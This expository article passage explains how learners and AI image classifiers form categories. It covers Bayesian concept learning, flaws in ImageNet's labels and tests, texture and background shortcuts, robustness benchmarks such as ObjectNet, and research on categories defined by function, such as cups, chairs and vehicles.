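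All this depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone takes three things out of the fridge and asks a teacher whether the word applies to each, the answers "yes, yes, yes" have a probability of 1 under all three hypotheses. The probability of each hypothesis then stays at one third, however many such examples follow. The size principle applies when the examples are drawn from the category, as they are when a teacher picks them to show what a word means. A set of labelled photographs from the web may fall between these two cases.

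### Where the hypotheses and priors come from

The table contains only three hypotheses because a person wrote down three. Suppose we add a fourth, that the word means only tomatoes, cucumbers and bell peppers. That category has three members, so the probability of the examples is 1/27, 37 times as high as for salad vegetables. With equal priors, the new hypothesis would have a probability of about 97 per cent, and the learner would not apply the word to anything new. The size principle always favours the smallest category that fits. It gives sensible results only because people don't seriously consider most small categories, which the formula doesn't explain.

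Context can affect the learner's conclusions through the priors. In a botany class, a student might give botanical fruits a prior of 98 per cent and the other two original hypotheses 1 per cent each. After seeing the tomato, the student would still give botanical fruits about 95 per cent. After the cucumber and the bell pepper, salad vegetables would be slightly ahead, with 56 per cent against 44. A real student might also wonder why every example belongs in a salad, and a good teacher would bring an acorn, which rules out salad vegetables. So the same tomato can support different conclusions in a kitchen and in a classroom, provided the learner knows which setting applies.

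An older and more basic problem is where the hypotheses come from. In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that if all learning consists of testing hypotheses, a learner must be able to represent a hypothesis before testing it. A child with no idea of a plant's ovary, or of anything that could define one, can't test whether "fruit" means a ripened ovary. On this view, learning can combine old concepts but never produce a really new one.

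Someone who hears "yellow" while looking at a banana could take it to mean all yellow things, or this banana, or this banana and that blue car. To limit such hypotheses, the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that people are born with a sense of which colours are alike, and that a learner considers only unbroken regions of this similarity space. That rules out a category made up of the banana and the blue car. But, as Clatterbuck and Gentry object, such a learner could learn only categories that correspond to simple regularities in what people perceive. The learner presumably couldn't learn what counts as a fruit under the European jam rules, which include both carrots and melons. Clatterbuck and Gentry propose that some kinds of learning change the similarity space itself, so that things that were once far apart become close.

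Something similar happens when a network reuses categories it has already learned. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* (2021) reports an early demonstration. A network first learned 2,000 kinds of object from photographs. The researchers then used its responses to those 2,000 kinds as features for learning 100 new ones. A car wheel, for instance, looks rather like a bicycle wheel and not much like a fence. When there were only a few examples to learn from, these features worked much better than features from earlier stages of the same network. Language models take this reuse much further because their training text covers recipes, botany and customs law. A few examples in a prompt may only need to indicate which familiar category the user has in mind, since they don't have to teach the model one from nothing.

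### A test on photographs

Jia and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian account works on real images. They took their hypotheses from ImageNet, which arranges its categories in a tree. One branch runs from blueberry through berry and edible fruit to natural object. They built 4,000 problems, each with five example photographs from one category and twenty new photographs. For each problem, five people judged which new photographs belonged.

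Their program first used a classifier to guess what each photograph showed, allowing for the classifier's typical mistakes, and then applied the size principle. Its prior favoured medium-sized categories, using a setting from an earlier study of human judgements. The program scored 67 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, while the best method without the size principle scored 57. An individual person, compared with the other four, scored 75.

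Misidentified photographs accounted for much of the remaining gap. The classifier named only 41 per cent of photographs correctly, which was respectable for its method at the time, and a version of the program that received the correct names scored 73. Today's vision models would make far fewer of those mistakes, but the tree would remain a limitation. In a strict tree, two categories can share members only if one contains the other. Salad vegetables and botanical fruits both include the tomato, but each also has members that the other lacks, so a strict tree cannot contain both categories.

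### Building priors into neural networks

A Bayesian program can only choose among the hypotheses someone gives it, and checking them all can be very slow. Neural networks are more flexible, but without a useful bias they need many examples. Several groups have therefore tried to train networks to have the bias of a Bayesian model.

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, did this for categories defined by short logical rules, such as "green or triangle". They generated 10,000 rules from a Bayesian model that makes short ones more likely. For each rule, they trained a copy of the network on a few examples, tested it, and adjusted the original network's starting values so that the next copy would learn better, which is a form of meta-learning. They compared the result with an experiment in which people learned to sort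 nine objects into two categories and then judged all sixteen possible objects. The network's answers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers. A network with random starting values accounted for none of it, but this is a weak comparison, because that network gave every object the same answer and so had apparently learned almost nothing in the short training allowed.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, applied the method to artificial languages and came close to a Bayesian learner, while a standard network needed about ten times as many examples. Critics doubt that the network really acquired a prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, point out that a Bayesian prior influences the learner throughout,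 whereas meta-learning only gives the network a good starting point. When they trained the networks for longer, performance on new strings got worse. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 38 of each, but the rule has no limit. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds that the bias a network acquires depends on its design and may not be the one the researchers wanted.

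*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) largely avoids the problem of longer training because its network does not train on each individual task. The network receives the examples as input and answers without changing its internal values. It was tested on Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden program has produced and judge which others it might produce. The Bayesian model for this game uses the size principle and 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 10" and "between 50 and 60". The network first learned to imitate this model almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997), then trained further on people's answers. The table shows how well different models predicted people's judgements of 51 new sets of numbers.

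| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Network trained only to imitate it | 0.65 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 |
| Bayesian model with priors refitted to people | 0.67 |
| Bayesian model with priors and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 |

Refitting the priors barely helped, but refitting the likelihoods as well closed most of the gap. The original model's error therefore seems to come less from its priors than from the size principle, or at least from the assumption that every member of a category is an equally likely example. That assumption was always doubtful for everyday categories, because people think of some members much more readily than others.

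People depart from the Bayesian model when the examples are 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favour "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by (50/16)², or about ten to one. The model therefore gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them unconvincing, and the network with both kinds of training gave answers consistent with a probability of 0.46 for "even numbers". People also leaned towards simple rules when Lake and colleagues tested logical categories such as "the largest blue object in the set". Some were tempted to accept any blue object, and the network learned to make the same mistake.

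Nobody has a list of hypotheses for "fruit" and "vegetable" as tidy as the one for numbers. An alternative is to learn the prior from data. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) presents a method for doing this when researchers have no prior beliefs to build in. The method works out which network settings are plausible from a collection of earlier datasets, so the learner's bias depends on which datasets are included.

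## What happens to an image classifier when the pictures change?

Several rules can fit the same training data, and an image classifier may learn one that works only for the kind of photograph it trained on. In the 2010s, classifiers often failed to recognize a chair that was lying on its side or photographed in a bathroom. The largest models of 2025 and 2026 make far fewer of these mistakes, though some weaknesses remain. Faulty tests partly explain some of the older failures.

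### Training a classifier

A standard classifier first uses a neural network to turn a photograph into an embedding, z. It then computes a score for each label k,

s_k = w_k · z + b_k,

which means that it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight for that label, adds up the results and adds a constant. Finally, a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …).

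Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives a photograph of a tomato a score of 2 for "fruit", 1 for "vegetable" and −2 for "furniture". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

Each training photograph has one correct label, and its loss is −ln(p_correct). The loss is 0.33 if the tomato's label is "fruit" and 1.33 if it is "vegetable". In the second case, training will raise the score for "vegetable" and lower the other two. Training repeats such small adjustments to weights throughout the network until the average loss stops falling.

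A photograph of a tomato doesn't show whether a cook or a botanist is asking what it is. If half the tomatoes in the training data are labelled "fruit" and half "vegetable", and the two groups of photographs are otherwise alike, the best a classifier can do is give each label a probability of 50 per cent. It might give the same probabilities for a blurred object that could be an apple or a carrot.

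The probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent, so a tomato can't be fully a fruit and fully a vegetable. The classifier can't output "none of these" either. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a photograph of a bicycle that scored −8, −9 and −12 would also come out as 72 per cent "fruit". Engineers can avoid both problems by training a separate yes-or-no output for each label, but the classifier still has no information about the purpose of the question.

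### Where ImageNet's labels came from

Most of the classifiers in this debate were trained on ImageNet, which took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet's makers found photographs for each category. They collected pictures from the web, with provisional labels based on captions and search results, then asked online workers whether each picture showed the proposed thing, without suggesting any alternatives. With this method, one worker could correctly confirm that a tomato was a fruit and another that it was a vegetable, so the final label would depend on what someone had searched for.

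Researchers can use the hierarchy to test a classifier on broader categories than it was trained on. They add up the probabilities of the narrower classes under each broad one, so that "tabby cat" counts towards "cat". This works well for cats, but if "tomato" has only one parent in the hierarchy, all of its probability counts towards either "vegetable" or "fruit", whatever the test is for.

The standard benchmark since 2012 has been a set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of which overlap or have confusing names. Two are called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, which have another class. A "tiger cat" is supposed to be a striped domestic cat. When Kisel and colleagues ran a vision-language model on the training photographs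 for that class, it identified 57 per cent as tabby cats, 24 per cent as tigers and 7 per cent as tiger cats. The model made some mistakes, but the class does contain a lot of tigers.

### Snow, grass and supermarket shelves

If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier can lower its loss by treating grass as evidence of a cow. It may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. The example illustrates this kind of shortcut but doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

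Ordinary test photographs often contain the same shortcut. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, 34 of the 50 planetarium photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training data. A classifier that could recognise only this building would get 68 per cent of the planetarium photographs right.

A classifier could also appear to understand context when it has only learned a shortcut. Suppose it is trained on supermarket photographs of tomatoes labelled "vegetable" and botanical plates of tomatoes labelled "fruit". It could learn to label a tomato "vegetable" when there are shelves behind it and "fruit" when there is white paper. On test images from the same two sources, it would seem to have learned both senses of the word. But if a botany student photographed a tomato in a shop, the classifier would label it "vegetable"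 because of the shelves, when the student needed "fruit".

People rely on backgrounds too, so using them isn't a fault in itself. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs by hand, with help from several models. At first the annotators marked every object they could find, but the labels then depended on how hard each person had looked, so the team decided to mark only objects that people notice straight away. Some of the objects marked at first covered only a few dozen pixels, and the annotators could recognise them only from their surroundings. This shows that people use context when an object is hard to see, but not that they would misidentify a cow in plain view because it was on a beach.

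Volkov and colleagues also tested how well models recognise objects when pictures show less of the background. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, SigLIP 2 learned from pictures paired with text, and Gemma 4 is a language model that accepts images. The table gives the percentage each got right.

| Model | Whole photograph | Tight crop, largest object | Tight crops, all objects | Wider crops |
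|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 77.8 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 65.8 |

EVA-02 scored 33 points lower on tight crops of all the objects than on whole photographs, but this exaggerates its dependence on backgrounds, because it had to name only one object in each photograph, whereas the crops required it to name every object, including small ones. On crops of the largest object alone, which make a fairer comparison, EVA-02 lost 11 points, SigLIP 2 lost 7 and Gemma 4 lost 6. All three models did better on wider crops, which extend until they reach another labelled object, than on the full set of tight crops.

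The models trained on more varied material seem to rely less on the background, although they still benefit from it. Cropping removes helpful surroundings without adding misleading ones, so we can't tell from these results how the models would handle a cow on a beach.

### Texture and shape

Another suspected shortcut was texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture suggested different answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four classifiers assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Leaving out answers that matched neither cue, the researchers calculated

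shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People's shape bias was 96 per cent. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 22 per cent, and the other three classifiers scored between 17 and 43 per cent.

A classifier can do well on ImageNet without learning the overall shapes of objects. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. The rules "has the outline of an elephant" and "has the skin of an elephant" both fit nearly all the training data, as the seed rule and the dessert rule do for fruit. To separate them, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent.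 It was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion than one trained on the original photographs.

Later work has cast doubt on the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the "texture" also contained recognisable outlines of the second object.

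Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away fine texture left a conventionally trained ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Cutting the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left it with only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The network seems to have depended mostly on small shapes, such as parts of an object's edge, which the cuts destroyed. But the smoothing removed only about half of the measurable texture, so the test may understate how much texture mattered.

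Better training closed much of the gap with people. A ResNet-50 with the same basic design but more modern training kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled photographs, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent. Of the models tested, those trained on images and text together came closest to people. The original claim that such networks are inherently biased towards texture therefore looks too strong, but older classifiers did use visual cues differently from people.

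### Chairs on their sides

People who post photographs online usually show objects the right way up and in their usual places. To get a less predictable collection, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home for *ObjectNet*. They randomly assigned each photographer one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and a box on the phone's screen showed how to line up the object. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object and did not allow anyone to train models on them.

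ImageNet has classes for 113 of those kinds. On these, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. This large drop was an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the examples a system trains on and those it is later given.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that part of the drop might come from showing whole scenes to classifiers trained on individual objects. That is plausible, but Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered. Wrong labels are even less likely to explain most of the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared classes, or about 2 per cent, are wrongly labelled. The real number would have to be many times higher to explain a 40-point drop.

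By 2024 the gap had narrowed, but rotating an object could still cause errors. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), GPT-4o correctly named every upright object and 85 per cent of the rotated ones. The best network without language training correctly named 70 per cent of the rotated ones.

The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) shows how far image classifiers have advanced since ObjectNet appeared. It learned from 5.4 billion pictures with text, and later from 22 million videos. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of the label names, so it needs no labelled examples of the test's classes. Its largest version got these results.

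| Test | What is different about the pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary web photographs | 85.4 |
| ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | random rotations, viewpoints and rooms | 88.2 |
| ObjectNet, all 313 classes | the same, with more labels | 79.0 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that are hard for older classifiers | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, toys and other depictions | 96.5 |
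| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 76.5 |

The old ObjectNet gap has disappeared for this model. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because choosing among 113 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000. Including all 313 classes lowers accuracy by 9 points to 79 per cent, which is still far above what 2018 classifiers achieved on the easier 113-class version.

The training data may explain much of the improvement. A chair on its side in a bathroom was unusual for a classifier trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but is probably much less so for one trained on billions of pictures. The result shows that broad training solves the practical problem, but it is weaker evidence that a network trained only on upright chairs could now recognise toppled ones.

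Sketches remain harder than photographs, though faulty labels may account for some of the errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 5 or 6 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch has wrong labels. In their own relabelled photographs, every model did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label photographs overall. GPT-5.4 scored about 2 points lower on the imitations, and EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 10 points lower. Similar species are also still hard to tell apart. The largest *Perception Encoder* model scored only 41 per cent on a test with 2,101 classes of living things.

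### When the answer key is wrong

Volkov and colleagues checked the validation labels and found that about 12 per cent were wrong. A third of the photographs needed more than one label, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Training with a single correct label per photograph leaves out these cases.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, while EVA-02's stayed at about 91. On photographs with one valid label, EVA-02 scored 97 per cent where the old label was right and 36 where it was wrong, while GPT-5.4 scored 81 and 46. EVA-02 had presumably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes, which would have helped it on the old test. The wrongly labelled photographs are also harder, since neither model did well on them.

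Testing a chatbot on a fixed list creates a further problem, because the chatbot may give an answer that isn't on the list. Earlier studies counted all such answers as wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead matched each one to the nearest label on the list. For GPT-4o this added only about 1 point, whereas correcting the labels added 6, taking it from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent. (They used 625 classes and left out most of the difficult wild animals, so this score can't be compared with GPT-5.4's.)

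The annotators then re-examined difficult photographs on which they and GPT-4o had disagreed. They adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of these cases, and still thought it was wrong in the rest. Faulty labels had therefore made chatbots look worse than they were. Even with corrected labels, GPT-5.4 remains well behind the best specialised classifiers on ImageNet's own list of classes.

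### Apple, orange and tie

A correct label can still mislead a model if the word has several meanings. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL which objects appeared in photographs. They compared its answers with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The smaller version of the model scored 83 on COCO, a collection with 80 mostly common categories, and 50 on Objects365, which has many rare or ambiguous categories.

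"Apple" can mean the fruit or the technology company, and "orange" can mean the fruit or the colour. "Tie" was supposed to mean a necktie but could refer to any knot. In Objects365, "mask" means a face mask and "marker" means a marker pen, and the model did especially badly on both.

To make the names clearer, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o give each one a broader category, a list of similar-looking things it doesn't cover, and more precise descriptions. Adding this information to an already improved procedure raised the score from 85.7 to 87.4 on COCO and from 57.6 to 58.9 on Objects365. Either ambiguous names caused only a small part of the trouble, or the added information didn't fully resolve the ambiguity. Many objects in Objects365 are also hard to recognise, and its human annotators made many mistakes.

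Qwen3-VL also seems to have used a shortcut based on words. Given the full list of COCO categories at once, it found about 94 per cent of the objects present, but about a third of its answers were wrong. It wrongly reported fewer objects when it had to answer yes or no to each category separately. Xie and colleagues think that when the model can't see something clearly, it adds objects whose names often occur with those it has already listed. In one street scene, for example, it listed a bus that wasn't there. This mistake is like calling something a wolf because of the snow, except that the misleading context comes partly from the model's own answer.

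The method for clarifying names would also have trouble with a tomato. For an apple, GPT-4o can supply the broader category "fruit", and the prompt then includes the statement that an apple is a type of fruit. For a tomato, GPT-4o would have to choose between "fruit" and "vegetable" with no information about what the labels were for.

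## Can machines recognise categories defined by use?

A barstool and a beanbag look very different, but both are seats. "Seat" is a functional category, meaning its members share a use more than an appearance. An image classifier learns from appearances, so it can recognise such a category only if an object's use shows in how it looks. It is also unclear what the classifier should learn, because people don't sort artefacts (things people make) by use alone.

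### Cups, bowls and mashed potatoes

In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels, including a series with handles and a fixed height but different widths. With no context, people used "bowl" only for fairly wide vessels, according to Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues in *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*. When people imagined mashed potatoes inside, they called narrower vessels bowls more often. Labov also had people imagine coffee or flowers in the vessels, and they were more likely to say "vase" when they imagined flowers.

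eCampusOntario's *The nature of lexical meaning*, a textbook chapter, has a redrawn version with five vessels. Most people agree that the narrowest is a cup and that the widest, which has no handle, is a bowl. They would probably call the middle one a bowl if it held macaroni cheese, and are more willing to call it a cup if it holds tea.

Labov turned his results into a formula for "cup", which a course handout, Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, reproduces. Let r be how far a round vessel's ratio of width to depth is from 1. People call the vessel a cup consistently if r is no greater than a limit r_b. Between r_b and a higher limit, r_t, they do so with probability

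P(cup) = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b).

The lower limit is a sum with one positive term for each cup-like feature the vessel has. Some of these features are visible, such as a single handle, a saucer or a tapering shape. Others describe what the vessel is used for, namely food, liquid food and hot liquid food.

In an invented example, a vessel is 1.6 times as wide as it is deep (so r is 0.6), r_t is 1, and the visible features give an r_b of 0.2. The probability of "cup" is then 0.4/0.8, or 50 per cent. If the vessel holds coffee, the drawing is unchanged, but the three uses together add another 0.2 to r_b and raise the probability to 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent.

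The mashed potato result fits the formula less easily. Being used for food is one of the cup-like features, so putting potatoes in a vessel with no known use should make "cup" more likely, but people became more likely to say "bowl". The formula works if people assume that an empty vessel with a handle is for hot drinks, because adding potatoes then removes two of the cup-like features. So people who name a vessel "without context" may already have a use in mind.

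### Function and the maker's intention

Some psychologists proposed that function is the core of an artefact concept, the part that decides whether an object belongs to the category when its appearance is misleading. Lance Rips found some support for this when he described an object that looked like an umbrella but had been manufactured to be a lampshade. People tended to classify it as a lampshade.

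Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested the idea on twelve categories. They had people describe what each kind of object is for, in enough detail to separate it from similar kinds, and checked that other people could recognise the object from the description. Then they kept the function and changed the physical features. One item, worn over a shirt for extra warmth, was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Forty people rated whether such objects belonged to the original category, in this case sweaters, on a scale from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is").

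Descriptions with ordinary features averaged 6.58, and those with unusual features averaged 4.35. Five of the twelve unusual objects scored below the midpoint, so the right function was not always enough.

A second experiment kept the objects' appearance the same and changed their function. Fifty-six people read descriptions of objects and judged whether each belonged to a category, for example whether a wedge-shaped thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides was a boat. The average rating was 6.54 when the objects had their normal functions. The table shows the ratings for other functions.

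| Function | Example | Mean rating | Items above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | holds dangerous criminals offshore | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Bizarre | shelters and transports marine animals | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Normal function ruled out | collects marine samples, with no people allowed aboard | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

So the usual function isn't strictly necessary either. Defending the function view by broadening a boat's function to carrying anything at all over water wouldn't distinguish boats from rafts and life preservers, which, as Malt and Johnson point out, do that too.

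Averages of 4.35 and 4.14 are close to the midpoint, which meant "can't decide", so function clearly matters. Changing the appearance lowered the average rating by 2.2 points, and ruling out the function lowered it by 2.4. The size of each drop depends on how drastic the change was, but these results don't suggest that appearance matters more than function.

Another proposal is that something is a chair because its designer meant it to serve as one. Hampton et al. credit this view to the psychologist Paul Bloom and others in a later paper on how people combine features. It handles some cases that are hard to explain by function. A chair with a broken leg is still a chair, although nobody can sit on it, and the builder of a boat that carries only instruments may still have meant it to be a boat. Intention isn't enough by itself, since heaping up some soil and declaring it a chair doesn't make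 it one. In Bloom's version, people infer the intention from an object's appearance and possible uses. That would explain the doubts about the rubber garment, because someone who set out to make a sweater would be unlikely to make such a thing.

Bloom's account is fairly encouraging for machine recognition. People cannot see the maker's intention either, so they have to infer it, and appearance is a large part of their evidence.

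### When a purpose moves the boundary

Waldon and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failure to find a single core. They think the properties that matter vary with context. A vehicle transports people or things, but so does an escalator. Requiring an engine would exclude the escalator, but also the sailboat, which people sometimes want to count as a vehicle.

They tested this on 200 people with twelve invented rules, such as a ban on electronic devices in a theatre. For each rule, people saw twelve pictures and chose the objects that would violate it or, for some rules, satisfy it. Some people saw only the rule, while others also read why the managers had made it, for instance because some objects emit distracting light, or because some make noise.

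People were most likely to count a torch as a banned device when the managers were worried about light. They counted a boombox most often when the worry was noise or when they read no reason. They counted a tablet computer almost regardless of the reason. Hardly anyone counted a candle, even when the worry was light, so people weren't judging by the purpose alone. Across all the rules, judgements of borderline objects varied more with the reason than judgements of clear members and clear non-members did, and judgements of about 72 per cent of objects changed little.

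Hampton and colleagues had expected this after their Chicago experiments, in which the stated purposes favoured no particular property and had little effect. However, people in the newer study were applying a rule. Someone might let a silent boombox into the theatre because the ban seems pointless in that case, while still thinking it is an electronic device.

People can also invent a category for a goal. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied examples such as things to save from a burning house, which might include children, pets, photograph albums and cash. These have little in common except that people would want to save them. People still find some members more typical than others, and in 1985 Barsalou reported that this depended on how well a member served the goal, rather than on how much it resembled the other members. For example, the ideal food for a strict diet has no calories,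 although most diet foods have some.

Given a range of diet foods, a learner that averages its examples would wrongly treat a moderately low-calorie one as the most typical. Someone who knows the goal can rank the foods correctly and also judge a food unlike any of the examples.

### Programs that reasoned from shape to use

Early researchers in artificial intelligence tried giving programs an object's function directly. In 1983 Patrick Winston and colleagues described a program that started with a cup defined by its function, as a stable, liftable, open vessel. The program also had descriptions of other objects that explained how physical features make a function possible. A brick is stable because its bottom is flat, a suitcase is liftable because it is light and has a handle, and a bowl can hold liquid because its hollow faces upwards.

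Given a description of a particular cup, the program combined these explanations to show that the cup met the definition. It could then write a rule for recognising cups by their physical features, as light objects with a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-facing hollow. It needed only one example because the explanation showed which features mattered. The rule left out the cup's colour, for instance, because the explanation didn't depend on it. The program would have needed another precedent to explain how people lift a paper cup, which has no handle.

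In 1991, Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer presented a program that recognised chairs from three-dimensional models. It looked for a surface of suitable size and height for sitting, checked that the surface had free space around it and that the object would stand stably, and then looked for surfaces that could support a back or arms. It had no stored chair shape. Stark and Bowyer tested it on more than 100 objects, and its answers largely agreed with people's.

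Both programs avoided a problem that image classifiers had in the 2010s. A program that identifies chairs by checking for somewhere to sit isn't thrown off by an unfamiliar outline or an odd texture. But both programs needed accurate descriptions of shape, which computers of the time could not reliably get from photographs. Winston's program read its descriptions in simple English. People also had to write the definition of each category by hand. Later versions of the chair program covered other furniture and dishes, but there are thousands of everyday categories, and some, such as "toy" or "gift", have no obvious link between shape and use.

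Even unlimited labour would not have solved the problem that Malt and Johnson found. A program that goes only by function would accept the rubber sweater as a sweater and reject a boat that can't carry people. It would be better at finding something to sit on than at predicting what people will call it.

### What image models learn about use

Current image models seem to learn quite a lot about what objects are used for, even though they are given no definitions of function. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested whether models' embeddings contain information about 278 attributes of objects, including visible attributes ("is green"), encyclopaedic ones ("grows on trees") and functional ones ("is eaten").

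The test used 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers represented each kind by the average embedding of its photographs for an image model, and by the embedding of its name for a language model. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier called a linear probe on some of the objects and tested it on the others. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so if it succeeds on new objects, the information must be fairly easy to read from the embedding.

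Models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on the encyclopaedic and functional attributes. Models trained on both images and text did slightly better than the language models. One of the image-only models, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures.

The labels for this test came partly from GPT-4o, because people leave out a lot when they list an object's properties. They mention a tiger's teeth but not a cat's. In the original lists, 28 things were marked as tasting good, and GPT-4o's labels raised the number to 335. Using these labels might have given language models an advantage, which makes the image models' performance more impressive. But the language models were small, so we can't judge from this comparison how much the largest current models know.

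An image model can do well on this test without working out what an object could be used for. Foods tend to look like other foods, so if the model places a new fruit near familiar fruits, the probe will probably get "is eaten" right. The test covers objects' normal uses, which usually correlate with appearance.

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) gave simple learning programs pictures labelled with words invented by Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", and tested whether the programs could apply the words to new pictures. The programs received the pictures as embeddings from a small version of DINOv2 that did not change during the experiment. Some words named one kind of thing, such as frogs. Others covered two kinds, whose embeddings were either close together or far apart.

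The learners did best on words for a single kind and nearly as well on words that joined similar kinds. On words that joined very different kinds, they performed close to chance. The simplest learner shows why. It averages the embeddings of a word's examples and gives each new picture the word with the nearest average. If a word covers both frogs and trucks, the average lies between the two groups and may not be close to either.

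The two kinds might look different but be related in meaning, as members of a functional category often are. Vera tested this with a larger set of 100 kinds, choosing pairs that were close in appearance but not in meaning, or the reverse. Visual distance accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in accuracy that closeness in meaning left unexplained, while closeness in meaning accounted for only 0.2 per cent of what visual distance left unexplained.

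That is a limit on learning functional words from appearance alone, but the experiment gave the learners nothing else to learn from. They received no definition or purpose, and the words were arbitrary labels to them. A person might also struggle to learn "things to save from a fire" from photographs of a cat and a passport without being told about the fire. A vision-language model can receive the purpose in words.

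### Bodies, data and goals

Theories of grounded cognition hold that concepts depend on what people sense and do with their bodies. If so, a language model might encode the fact that a hammer drives nails but lack some of what a carpenter knows about hammers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such a gap by comparing people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four language models. The ratings covered six senses, movements of five parts of the body, and seven general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. People had rated, for example, how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

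People differ in their ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person would. The table counts the properties for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Type of property | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Gemini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The models were weakest on movement overall. Xu and colleagues suggest this could be because texts seldom describe movements or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

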